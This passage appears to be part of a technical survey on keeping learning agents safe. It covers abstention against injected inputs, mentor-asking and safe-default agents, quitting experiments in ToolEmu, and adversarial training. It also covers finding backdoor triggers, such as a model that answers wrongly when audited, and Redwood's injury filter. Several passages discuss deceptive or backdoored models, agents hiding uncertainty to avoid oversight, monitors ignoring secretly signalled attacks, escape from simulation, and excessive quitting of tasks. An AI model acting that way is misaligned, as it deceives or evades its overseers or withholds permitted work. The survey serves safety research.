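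The resulting trade-off is on the order of T^α mistakes against dT^(1−α) abstentions on ordinary inputs, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. Blanchard and colleagues run several copies of the tree side by side to prove that, for each VC dimension, there is a class for which no learner can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

When the two kinds of error balance, both are on the order of √(dT), or about 3,200 for a million rounds and d = 10. That estimate leaves out constants, and the explicit limit on mistakes at this setting is about 21,500, compared with 480 when the learner is given P. Again ignoring constants, reducing mistakes to 32 would raise the number of abstentions allowed on ordinary inputs to 316,000.

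This result replaces two bounds from earlier in 2026, at least for adversaries that choose their injections in advance. Edelman and Goel showed that for halfspaces in the plane, the total number of errors over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). Yu and Blanchard, in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension d, with about T^(3/4) mistakes and d²T^(3/4) abstentions. For a million rounds and d = 10, the abstention bound exceeds the number of rounds.

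### Adaptive adversaries and hidden labels

A jailbreaker reads each reply before writing the next prompt. The new trade-off doesn't cover this case because it assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes its injected inputs and their positions before the stream starts. If the injections depend on earlier ordinary inputs, reordering the ordinary inputs would change the injections too, so the argument about random order fails.

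Yu and Blanchard found a way around this for classes with a finite reduction dimension, which roughly means that fixing a few labels can leave only a moderate number of different sets of remaining rules. Halfspaces have this property. The method runs many candidate learners, each treating a different selection of past inputs as ordinary. One of these selections has to be right, so the method combines the learners' predictions and gives less weight to learners that make mistakes.

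Blanchard and colleagues improved the method until its errors also grew as √T, apart from some very large factors. For halfspaces in the plane, these include 2⁵ × (log T)⁵, which is about 16 million when T is a million, so the bound is larger than the number of inputs and guarantees nothing. Edelman and Goel's T^(2/3) bound also covers adaptive adversaries, and may still be better for streams of realistic length. Nobody knows whether every class with a finite VC dimension can have a guarantee against adaptive adversaries when P is unknown.

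Labels may also stay hidden after an abstention, as when a bank declines a loan and doesn't find out whether the borrower would have repaid it. If a learner stored only the labels it saw, its own decisions would shape its history, which again breaks the argument about random order. Blanchard and colleagues' version stores every input without its label, uses labels only after mistakes, and periodically restarts with the full class of rules. Against an oblivious adversary, it achieves the same trade-off up to constant factors, plus extra abstentions on the order of d(log T)³. This extra term is about 30,000 in the running example, but it matters less as the stream gets longer. The guarantee for adaptive adversaries also holds when labels are hidden.

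### How much of this carries over to agents

The injection model suits agents better than PQ learning does because the learner decides about each input as it arrives and needs no clean training set. Yu and Blanchard suggest that an abstention could trigger a conservative default policy or human review.

Blanchard and colleagues' example is a computer that guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. A wrong guess wastes some computation, abstaining just means waiting, and the computer always finds out the right answer. Few agents have these advantages.

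Like the earlier theorems, these assume that each input has one correct label, but an agent may have several acceptable actions. Even random label errors make learning harder, because a single label no longer rules anything out. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs and extends the model to noisy labels, but only for simple thresholds like the shelf limit. Its learner waits until it has enough labels from the middle third of the disputed range before it narrows the range. Guarantees for more general classes with noisy labels remain an open problem.

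The learner also has to know a simple class that contains the correct rule. With a VC dimension of one million, the limit for a learner that knows P would be 48 million mistakes in a million rounds. Even for simpler classes, computing the potential typically takes time exponential in d. The proofs also assume that the ordinary inputs don't depend on the learner's earlier answers, which is false for most agents.

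As with PQ learning, an adversary can also influence where the errors permitted by the guarantee occur. Edelman and Goel point out that an attacker could use many injections to make the learner wrong about one chosen ordinary input, while the total number of errors stayed low. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but it is much less acceptable when the chosen input is a patient's data.

The most serious obstacle for agents is still irreversible harm, since any one of the 480 permitted mistakes could be catastrophic. The learner deliberately guesses when it is unsure and a wrong answer would be informative, and an adversary can choose which uncertain inputs to send. The learner could avoid all mistakes by abstaining whenever the remaining rules disagree, but it might then never act, even for a class as simple as intervals.

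## Can an agent stay safe by asking for help or taking a safe default action?

An agent that can't safely learn by trial and error needs either someone to ask or a way to experiment only where a mistake would do little harm.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions that it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, which gives 0 forever. The agent has no evidence about which action is which until it takes one, and then it can't leave the state it reaches. Whatever its strategy, its chance of ending up in Hell is at least 50% under at least one of the two possible matchings of actions to states. Over a million steps, its expected regret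 in that case is at least about 500,000.

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem. Some results let the agent restart after each episode, or assume that it can reach any state from any other. Others compare the agent with the best policy from its current state onwards, so an agent in Hell counts as optimal because nothing it does there matters. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms designed to meet such standards in general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter reach a similar conclusion in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020).

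### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar states

An agent can solve Heaven or Hell if, before acting, it asks a mentor who knows the right action. But an agent that always asks is no use, so the share of steps on which it asks should fall towards zero as the run gets longer.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent can't always stay safe by asking a mentor for help, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe. The agent can't observe the risk or use the mentor's answer in one section to learn which action is safe in another.

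For example, suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will take the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is less than 1 in 50,000, whereas the mentor would certainly avoid it.

A guarantee therefore needs further assumptions. The most important one in the 2025 paper is local generalisation, which means that advice about one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action in state s. The assumption is that, for some number L and any two states s and s′,

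|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. It is enough for this class to have finite Littlestone dimension, even if an adversary picks every state. Finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary can't make any state more than a fixed number of times as likely as it is under a baseline distribution. It is an open question whether finite VC dimension is always enough against an unrestricted adversary.

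The agent then follows three steps:

1. Predict the mentor's action with an ordinary learning algorithm, which the agent trains by asking questions at random times.
2. Among the earlier states where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, find the nearest one in which the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or there is no such state, ask the mentor and copy the answer. Otherwise, take the predicted action.

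At the start of Heaven or Hell there are no earlier states, so the agent asks.

Because the mentor's policy is learnable, the predictions are wrong only a limited number of times, M. The agent acts on a wrong prediction only if the mentor took the same action in a state within distance ε, so local generalisation implies that each mistake adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. Together, the mistakes add at most LεM. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, 50 mistakes add at most five percentage points.

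The last part of the proof turns this into a guarantee about reward. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, a mistake immediately reduces the reward by at most 1, and a catastrophe reduces it by at most T over the whole run. The regret relative to the mentor is therefore at most M + T × LεM.

A smaller ε makes mistakes less harmful but means more questions. If states have n dimensions, the number of questions needed to cover them grows as 1/εⁿ. Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), which makes both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

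T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

This is slower than T, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often. In one dimension, and ignoring the other factors in the bound, it would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps. In ten dimensions it would ask about 530,000, and the share of steps with a question would fall to 1% only after 10^44 steps.

The result requires local generalisation. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to predict every action correctly whenever it didn't ask. The 2024 paper shows that this is impossible even for some classes with a finite VC dimension. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent measures similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is wider than 3 mm, so a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot are not similar in the relevant sense,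 although their sizes are close.

### Earlier agents that defer

Kosoy proved a comparable guarantee for much smaller problems. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how an adviser behaves. The guarantee requires that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that, in every state, it has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

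The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. It takes an action on its own only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the adviser. In Heaven or Hell, each action is one the adviser would never take under one of the two hypotheses, so the agent delegates, and the adviser's choice reveals which hypothesis is true.

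Kosoy's adviser can be far from optimal, because the agent works out which of the adviser's safe actions is best. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent nearly matches its mentor. If H is roughly the number of steps over which the agent values reward, Kosoy's regret bound grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). But the worst-case regret bound also grows at least as fast as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so the bound guarantees nothing until H is around a trillion, even ignoring the other factors.

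In Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent keeps a set of plausible models of the world and follows the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. This resembles planning in a robust MDP, except that the set depends on the agent's experience. In Heaven or Hell, both actions are worthless in the worst case, so the agent has reason to defer to a mentor. If its set of candidate models is suitable, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before.

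Plaut and colleagues object that the reward guarantees in this line of work compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent can meet them even after causing a disaster. Tracking which models are plausible also usually takes too much computation in a complex environment.

Cohen and Hutter, with Neel Nanda, later applied the same kind of caution to imitation. Their agent keeps several plausible models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The rest of the time, it asks for help. For example, suppose one model gives braking a probability of 0.7 and swerving 0.3, while another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The agent then brakes with probability 0.7, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.2. It asks less often as the models' predictions converge.

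### Acting without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with a safe default action. At each step, the agent sees an input x and either commits, following a policy it learned earlier, or abstains by taking the default action. If it abstains, it always earns 0 and learns nothing about what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

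The agent has one fully familiar input, the origin, where committing earns a positive reward. It measures how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from the origin, ‖x‖. The reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance. Inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the agent's actions don't affect later inputs.

Even in this simplified setting, an agent that ignores distance when it explores can have infinite expected regret. This can happen if it always commits on its first step and very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. But caution can't always prevent large regret. Suppose L = 1, the run lasts 1,000 steps and every input lies at distance 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. An agent that commits once to find out could lose 999, while one that never commits could miss out on a total of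 1,000.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin. It divides the region into small cubes and keeps committing in each one until the rewards show that committing there does harm. Outside the region it always abstains. Longer runs have larger regions, but the region doesn't widen during a run. The expected regret, measured against the best choice at each step, is on the order of

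(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where n is the number of dimensions and σ measures the noise in the rewards.

The first term covers mistakes inside the region. Because rewards can change only so fast, the agent can judge a whole cube from a few attempts. The same limit, together with the positive reward at the origin, keeps the loss from any one attempt to about L ln T, which is about 14 for L = 1 and a million steps. The second term covers rewards that the agent misses by abstaining outside the region. Because the distribution is fixed, the share of inputs that lie outside shrinks as T grows. Both terms therefore grow more slowly than T.

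The guarantee is weak for runs of ordinary length. In one dimension, with L + σ² = 1 and the hidden constant ignored, its first term is 1.9 million for a million steps, whereas an agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most one million.

Under the theorem, a loss is also acceptable if it is small compared with the length of the run, T. That makes sense for money, but not if the loss is a patient's death. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any particular error in their model stops being catastrophic if T is large enough. Actions in the model don't affect later inputs, so it has no traps. It therefore covers enormous immediate losses but not the permanent consequences in Heaven or Hell.

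### Help-seeking in CoinRun

All these methods rely on the agent recognising when it can't handle a situation. The CoinRun agent that runs past a relocated coin is a difficult test, because it looks competent throughout. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help and found that this consistently improved its performance. But when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, in which case a detector that reads only that state can't detect that the coin has moved.

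Plaut reports a follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in which an expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The experimenters varied how readily the agent asked under each method and compared its average reward with that of an agent that asked at random at the start of a level. Two standard ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. One used an ensemble, a group of models whose disagreement signals uncertainty. The other, SVDD, draws a boundary around the training data and flags whatever falls outside. Plaut suggests that these methods missed the shift because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the changes researchers usually test them on.

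Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every time step. If that probability were 1%, the agent would ask in about 39% of levels that last 50 steps and 99% of levels that last 500. An agent that has missed the coin tends to take longer, so it is more likely to ask in the levels where it needs help. As Plaut notes, asking at random works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wrong goal were fatal, help would often come too late.

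Some evidence suggests that language models' probabilities can also help identify when they are wrong. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was a poor estimate of how often it was right, but it still helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, especially in more capable models. A developer could therefore have a model ask for help when this probability falls below a threshold, though the study tested questions with one correct answer, not tasks with several steps.

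*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark that tests how well an agent decides when to hand control to an expert. The agent has no contact with experts during training, so it must learn when to ask for help without seeing examples of that help.

### Permission to quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested a simple default action for tool-using language models, which was to stop the task and explain why. They gave 12 models 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test in which another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The requests are innocent but leave out something important, and the simulator is designed to create situations where the agent is likely to fail. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note,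 but the note contains two addresses.

Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said the model could quit, and the third told it to quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permitting the models to quit raised average safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The third set of instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

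The averages hide large differences between models. These are the results for four of them, without any mention of quitting and then with the detailed instructions:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

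Safety rose by an average of 0.64 in the six proprietary models and about 0.15 in the six open-weight models. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 in the first group and rose by about 0.04 in the second. Most of the models initially scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness, so stopping could not lower their scores by much. It may reduce helpfulness more in newer models that complete more of these tasks.

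An agent that stops before taking any risky action earns the full 3 points for safety. If Claude 4 Sonnet had earned 3 points every time it quit, its average on the tasks it continued would have been only about 0.2. So either it often quit after doing something risky, or it scored very low on safety on the tasks it continued. In both cases, it failed to stop in time on many tasks where stopping mattered.

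Plaut also notes that the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the option to quit, because no set of instructions stressed safety without mentioning quitting. Stopping can also be unsafe, for instance halfway through moving a company's database.

### Agents that would rather not ask

Plaut agrees with the objection that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty so that nobody interfered. He replies that asking for help is meant to be part of the training that makes an agent aligned, not a way to catch a misaligned one after deployment. Designers would build the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, which would give it a reason to ask.

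The agent in the mentor theorems comes close to this design. It never observes rewards, so it can learn what to do only from the mentor. But the reply assumes that training has produced the right kind of uncertainty and that this uncertainty persists under distribution shift. The CoinRun agent wasn't deceptive, but nothing in its training had taught it to ask for help when the coin was in a new place.

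A developer could instead put the decision to ask for help in a separate program, as the theorems allow. The program's rule for comparing distances doesn't depend on what the agent reports about itself, so a deceptive policy can't simply switch it off. But if the program measures distance using the agent's internal state, the agent's training still determines which differences the program can detect.

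### Inputs that look familiar

If the distance measure is accurate, an adversary gains little by choosing familiar inputs. The mentor theorem covers an adversary that picks states close to ones the agent has asked about. Each mistake in such a state adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe, and the number of mistakes is limited.

The adversary gains much more if it can fool the distance measure. Suppose it alters a dangerous situation so that it appears within 0.001 of a safe one. The agent won't ask for help, and a single wrong action could cause a catastrophe. Local generalisation can hold for this faulty measure only if L is at least about 1,000, and then the bound on the harm from a mistake is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has.

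An attacker can also make inputs look unfamiliar, so that the agent overwhelms its mentor with questions. The mentor theorem's limit on questions grows with the nth power of the distance between the furthest states, where n is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, doubling that distance can require up to eight times as many questions. If Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor, an adversary can make it abstain forever by sending only distant inputs. This does no direct harm if abstaining is safe, but it gives the agent's owner a reason to lower the threshold for acting.

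## Can a simulated adversary find the failures before deployment?

An agent that asks a mentor for help has to notice that it needs help, and the mentor has to answer in time. In 2016 Paul Christiano suggested asking the questions before deployment. Developers would invent dangerous situations, let the agent respond to them in simulation and ask a judge whether each response was catastrophic. A mistake in a simulation harms nobody, so the agent can learn even from mistakes that would be irreversible in reality.

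### Learning with catastrophes

In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. Classifiers fit the model too, since a classifier's transcript is one input and its label.

The judge is an oracle, such as a quality-control analyst, that decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people had a right to expect it to cope. Developers can show the oracle any sequence of observations and actions, including ones that never happened, so training can start before the first real episode. The agent can't consult the oracle during a real episode because an analyst wouldn't have time to review each action.

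One catastrophe in a real episode counts as total failure, so an algorithm has one score for its probability of catastrophe and another for the reward it earns if it avoids one. Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever nature does. The aim is to earn as much reward as the best of these policies.

With unlimited access to the oracle, developers can harden any learning algorithm by following these steps before each real episode:

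1. Run the agent in every possible environment, looking for a catastrophic transcript.
2. If there is one, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If there is none, start the real episode.

This process converges if the learning algorithm is competent. A safe policy would have earned at least 0 in the same environment, so each catastrophe puts the agent at least one point further behind the best safe policy. A competent learner can fall behind by only a limited amount before it matches that policy, so the search can find only a limited number of catastrophes. But competence is a strong condition here, because the search picks the learner's examples as an adversary would. If every wrong answer in the shelf problem were a catastrophe, the search might keep finding new ones forever.

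Step 1 takes the most computation. Even if the agent observes only one bit at each time step, the number of possible observation sequences doubles with every step. After 300 steps there are 2^300, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### A game between agent and adversary

Adversarial training replaces the exhaustive search with a second learner, the adversary. The agent and the adversary take turns, with the agent choosing actions and the adversary acting as the environment by choosing what the agent observes. The adversary wins if the oracle classifies the resulting transcript as catastrophic.

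Before each real episode, the agent and the adversary play until the adversary has lost N games in a row. When the adversary wins, the transcript goes into the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and into the adversary's with a reward of +1, and the count restarts. The adversary receives −1 for each loss.

A long run of losses only limits how often this adversary can beat the current agent, and a different adversary might still win. Christiano hoped the adversary would become good enough that if it couldn't make the agent fail, naturally occurring inputs wouldn't either. But he saw serious problems with the approach and didn't expect it to work on its own. One difficulty is that an adversary that always loses gets the same reward every time, which gives it no information about how to improve.

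### Judging outcomes or decisions

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected to the assumption that some policy is safe in every environment. Suppose the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the oracle evaluates only outcomes. Then for any outcome the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. No policy is safe in that environment, so the hardening process never ends.

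Developers could limit what the environment can do, but then the guarantee would cover only environments within those limits. Alternatively, the oracle could count a decision as catastrophic only if the agent could have known that its actions would cause something bad. By this standard, a self-driving car makes a catastrophic decision if it speeds up to 65 mph in a residential street and hits a pedestrian, but not if it brakes at once and still hits someone who jumped in front of it.

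Shah notes that judging decisions changes the training goal from preventing every catastrophe to keeping the agent reliably corrigible, meaning open to human correction. The oracle would also need to understand the agent's decisions. Christiano accepts that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. He thinks the judge would have to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent and has a way to find out what the agent knows.

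### What a rough guess about danger is worth

An adversary doesn't have to be very accurate to save a huge amount of testing. *Online Learning 2* shows this using an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor. A learner has K candidate policies and must choose one to deploy. It first has an exploration phase, in which catastrophes are acceptable because they are only simulated. When it tries a policy on an input x, it sees the reward, which is between 0 and b, and the risk c(x), which is the chance that the policy causes a catastrophe on x. The payoff is

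reward − c(x)/τ,

where τ is a very small risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million points.

The obvious method is to test every policy on inputs from the deployment distribution Q, which the learner is assumed to know. To find a policy whose average payoff is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs on the order of

K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ)/ε²

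tests. The number is enormous because a single payoff can be as low as −1/τ, and rare catastrophes take a long time to show up in an average.

Taylor's learner also uses a guess about where the danger lies. For each policy, let F be the distribution of inputs on which its catastrophes happen:

F(x) = Q(x)c(x) / (average of c under Q).

F is unknown, but the learner has a guess, G, that contains a "grain of truth". This means that, for some known number a, G(x) is at least F(x)/a for every input x. For example, if a is 100 and half of a policy's catastrophes happen in fog, at least 0.5% of the inputs drawn from G must be foggy.

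To score a policy, the learner draws one input x from Q and another input x′ from G, and calculates

reward on x − min{a(b + ε), Q(x′)c(x′)/(G(x′)τ)}.

Dividing by G(x′) corrects for the fact that G produces dangerous inputs more often than Q does. Suppose a policy always crashes in thick fog and never otherwise, and that thick fog makes up one in a million inputs from Q but 1% of inputs from G. The obvious method encounters fog once in a million tests and penalises the crash by a million points, while Taylor's encounters it once in a hundred tests and penalises it by 100 points. The average penalty is one point per test either way, but Taylor's method exposes the problem much sooner.

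The cap, a(b + ε), limits each penalty without letting a dangerous policy win. The grain of truth ensures that no single penalty exceeds a times the policy's true average penalty, so the cap has no effect on a policy whose true average is below b + ε. If the true average is b + ε or more, the capped average is still at least b + ε, so the policy scores −ε or lower. That is too low to win because, under the model's assumptions, at least one policy carries no risk and therefore scores at least 0.

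With this method, the number of tests is on the order of

K × (b + a(b + ε))² × ln(1/δ)/ε²,

which depends on a instead of 1/τ. Take ten policies, with b = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, τ at one in a million and a = 100. Ignoring constants, the obvious method needs about 3 × 10^15 tests and Taylor's needs about 37 million. At a thousand tests a second, that is the difference between 95,000 years and ten hours.

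In the comments on *Online Learning 2*, Christiano questioned why the cost grows with the square of *a*. He suggested that the method wasn't using the fact that the target probability of catastrophe is zero. A learner could draw inputs from G and reject any policy that fails on one. If a policy is certain to fail on its dangerous inputs, each draw has at least a 1/*a* chance of exposing it, so with *a* = 100, 300 draws would catch a flawed policy about 95% of the time.

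Taylor replied that the square was almost certainly unnecessary and that a more careful statistical argument could probably remove it, because the best policies have low average penalties. Taylor's approach trades risk against reward, while the simpler check requires zero risk. The two coincide when τ is zero.

This difference matters if an adversary can change Q after training. In the example, Taylor's method could select a policy with a catastrophe risk of about one in a million under Q. An adversary who can repeat the fatal input can raise that risk to 100%. The simpler check looks for dangerous inputs however rare they are under Q, so it gives better protection, provided G contains a grain of truth for every policy.

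The post acknowledges that such a guess may be very hard to find, that the learner might not know Q, and that exploration would no longer be safe if an AI system could escape its simulation. A sequel, *Online Learning 3*, lets an adversary choose the inputs and makes the learner decide when to explore. It proves that both the regret and the number of exploration steps can grow more slowly than the length of the run. But the learner still needs estimates of how often to check for catastrophes. These must never be too low, and their sum can be too high by at most a constant factor.

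### Failures that get harder to find

In 2018 Christiano gave a reason to doubt that any search will find every failure. Suppose it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. The tenth takes 17 minutes and the 25th takes more than a year. Running the search on a thousand times as many computers finds only about ten more failures in the same time. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce many kinds of failure that the trainers never found.

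The remaining failures may be rare for one agent but common across many copies. If deployment exposes failures at the same rate as the search did, the failures after the 25th will together occur about once every 2^25 seconds, or 388 days. A million copies running at once would together have one about every 34 seconds. If the 25th failure were a policy's only remaining flaw and the search ran one test a second, the value of *a* in Taylor's model would be about 34 million.

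Christiano used the doubling only as an illustration, and nobody has shown that real failures follow this pattern. If there are only a few failures, a search might find them all, but the developers would not know that it had.

Christiano listed several ways to make the adversary's job easier:

- Developers could use interpretability tools, which analyse a network's internal workings, to show the adversary where to look.
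- The adversary could also win by making the model reason in a way that might lead to catastrophe in some other situation.
- The adversary could directly control part of the model's internal computation. Developers would have to limit this power, since otherwise it could trivially cause a failure that no real input would produce.
- Developers could simplify the agent's inputs so that they are easier to fake. For example, a car could receive a list of nearby objects instead of camera images.
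- The adversary could be made more capable by combining the work of many people and AI systems.

He also suggested combining adversarial training with formal verification, which looks for a proof that no bad input exists.

Shah replied that such help might be enough for the adversary to find every failure, but that it would be very hard to know whether it had. The search has to find every way the agent could fail, because any one it misses could cause a catastrophe. He still supported the research because it would remove some failures.

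Christiano warned that if developers repeatedly find failures by looking inside a model and then train them away, they may be left with only the failures they can't understand. He thinks they should treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rethink the project, unless they have great confidence in their tools.

### Asking the model where it would fail

A language model may contain information about when it would behave badly. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) consider a model that behaves well in one context but in some sense "knows" of a related context in which it would misbehave, perhaps by ignoring a security bug. They want a method for finding the second context from the first. It is easy to check a proposed context by running the model on it, but finding a bad one is hard, and they reported that no approach had worked yet.

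Such a method could help when developers use one AI system to monitor another. If the monitor ignores attacks that contain a secret signal, the method could find the signal. It could also help with debate, a training scheme in which AI systems argue against each other, by finding strong arguments that both sides were avoiding. Developers could occasionally run a search that takes a lot of compute and use the results to train classifiers that need less. AISI suggests that bad contexts could also make training data more like deployment and so reduce the distribution shift.

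But the model may not have this information in a usable form. Irving and his co-authors accept that building a whole bad context might be harder for a model than detecting that one exists. A commenter on the proposal argued that models probably don't store a list of situations in which they would misbehave, and may instead work out what to do when a situation arises. The commenter suggested searching for scenarios that the model treats as realistic, reasons about coherently and then handles badly.

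Another commenter pointed out that, with enough optimisation of the input, it seems possible to jailbreak any language model into saying almost anything. If so, every model has bad contexts, and finding one doesn't show that the model has bad aims. The reply was that one can still meaningfully ask whether a model would go wrong "of its own accord" on inputs that nobody had designed to break it. Even a complete answer to that question would not make a model robust to hostile users, because the question leaves out many of the attacks they would try.

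One possible way to exclude artificial inputs is to search only for natural-sounding text. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested methods that try to do this. Their benchmark has 715 tasks, including ten models with planted triggers. One of these models answers science questions wrongly when a system log indicates that it is being audited. The main method they built on replaces one word or word fragment at a time, using the model's gradients to choose promising replacements and penalising unnatural text.

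In one task, the search had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would predict that experts would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". It produced a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, exploiting the medical meaning of "rash". Graham and colleagues improved the balance between natural text and strong effects by using suggestions from other language models during the search, but they concluded that existing methods still lacked the fluency and control needed for practical safety work. Asking a capable language model to write the text can work when the context reveals the trigger, but it is less effective at finding the strongest triggers.

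Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning instead of exact words, such as a sign that the model has been deployed. They recovered the triggers in models with toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

It might be simpler to ask the model what its trigger is. One obstacle is the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns to go from A to B often can't go from B to A. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger may therefore be unable to name the trigger when someone describes the misbehaviour. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) reports that also training models on reversed examples did not reliably fix this, but that adding a stage of reinforcement learning led some models to state their triggers accurately. This ability often appeared quite suddenly.

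Another approach is to get the model to repeat its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant them. Simple prompts can often make these models reveal whole examples, including the trigger and the bad response. This helps detect tampering with the training data, but it would not have exposed the CoinRun agent's proxy goal, which didn't come from tampered data.

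## How well have trained defences held up in practice?

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training on a language model, in a project Christiano had proposed. The goal was a text filter that would almost never let through a sentence in which somebody gets hurt.

### The injury filter

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model that took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. The new sentence counted as a catastrophe if it introduced a physical injury to any character. Human contractors judged the sentences because no simple program can recognise every injury.

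The team left the writing model alone and trained a second, smaller model as a filter. The filter gave each sentence a score for how likely it was to contain an injury, and the system drew new sentences from the writer until one scored low enough. The filter first learned from about 166,000 labelled excerpts. Then came three rounds of attacks, and after each round the team retrained the filter on the failures:

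- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, watching the filter's score as they typed.
- Another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased earlier examples, which added 12,514 more.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

The final filter rejected any sentence with a score above 0.18%, which was strict enough to throw out more than half of what the writer proposed. This hardly affected the quality of the stories. When people compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, and 50% would have meant no loss.

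The team then tested the filter on about 100,000 new excerpts, 2,447 of which contained an injury, and it missed two of those. But the version that had received no adversarial training also missed two when it was about equally strict, so the reliability came from the strict cut-off. The test also produced too few misses to detect a modest improvement.

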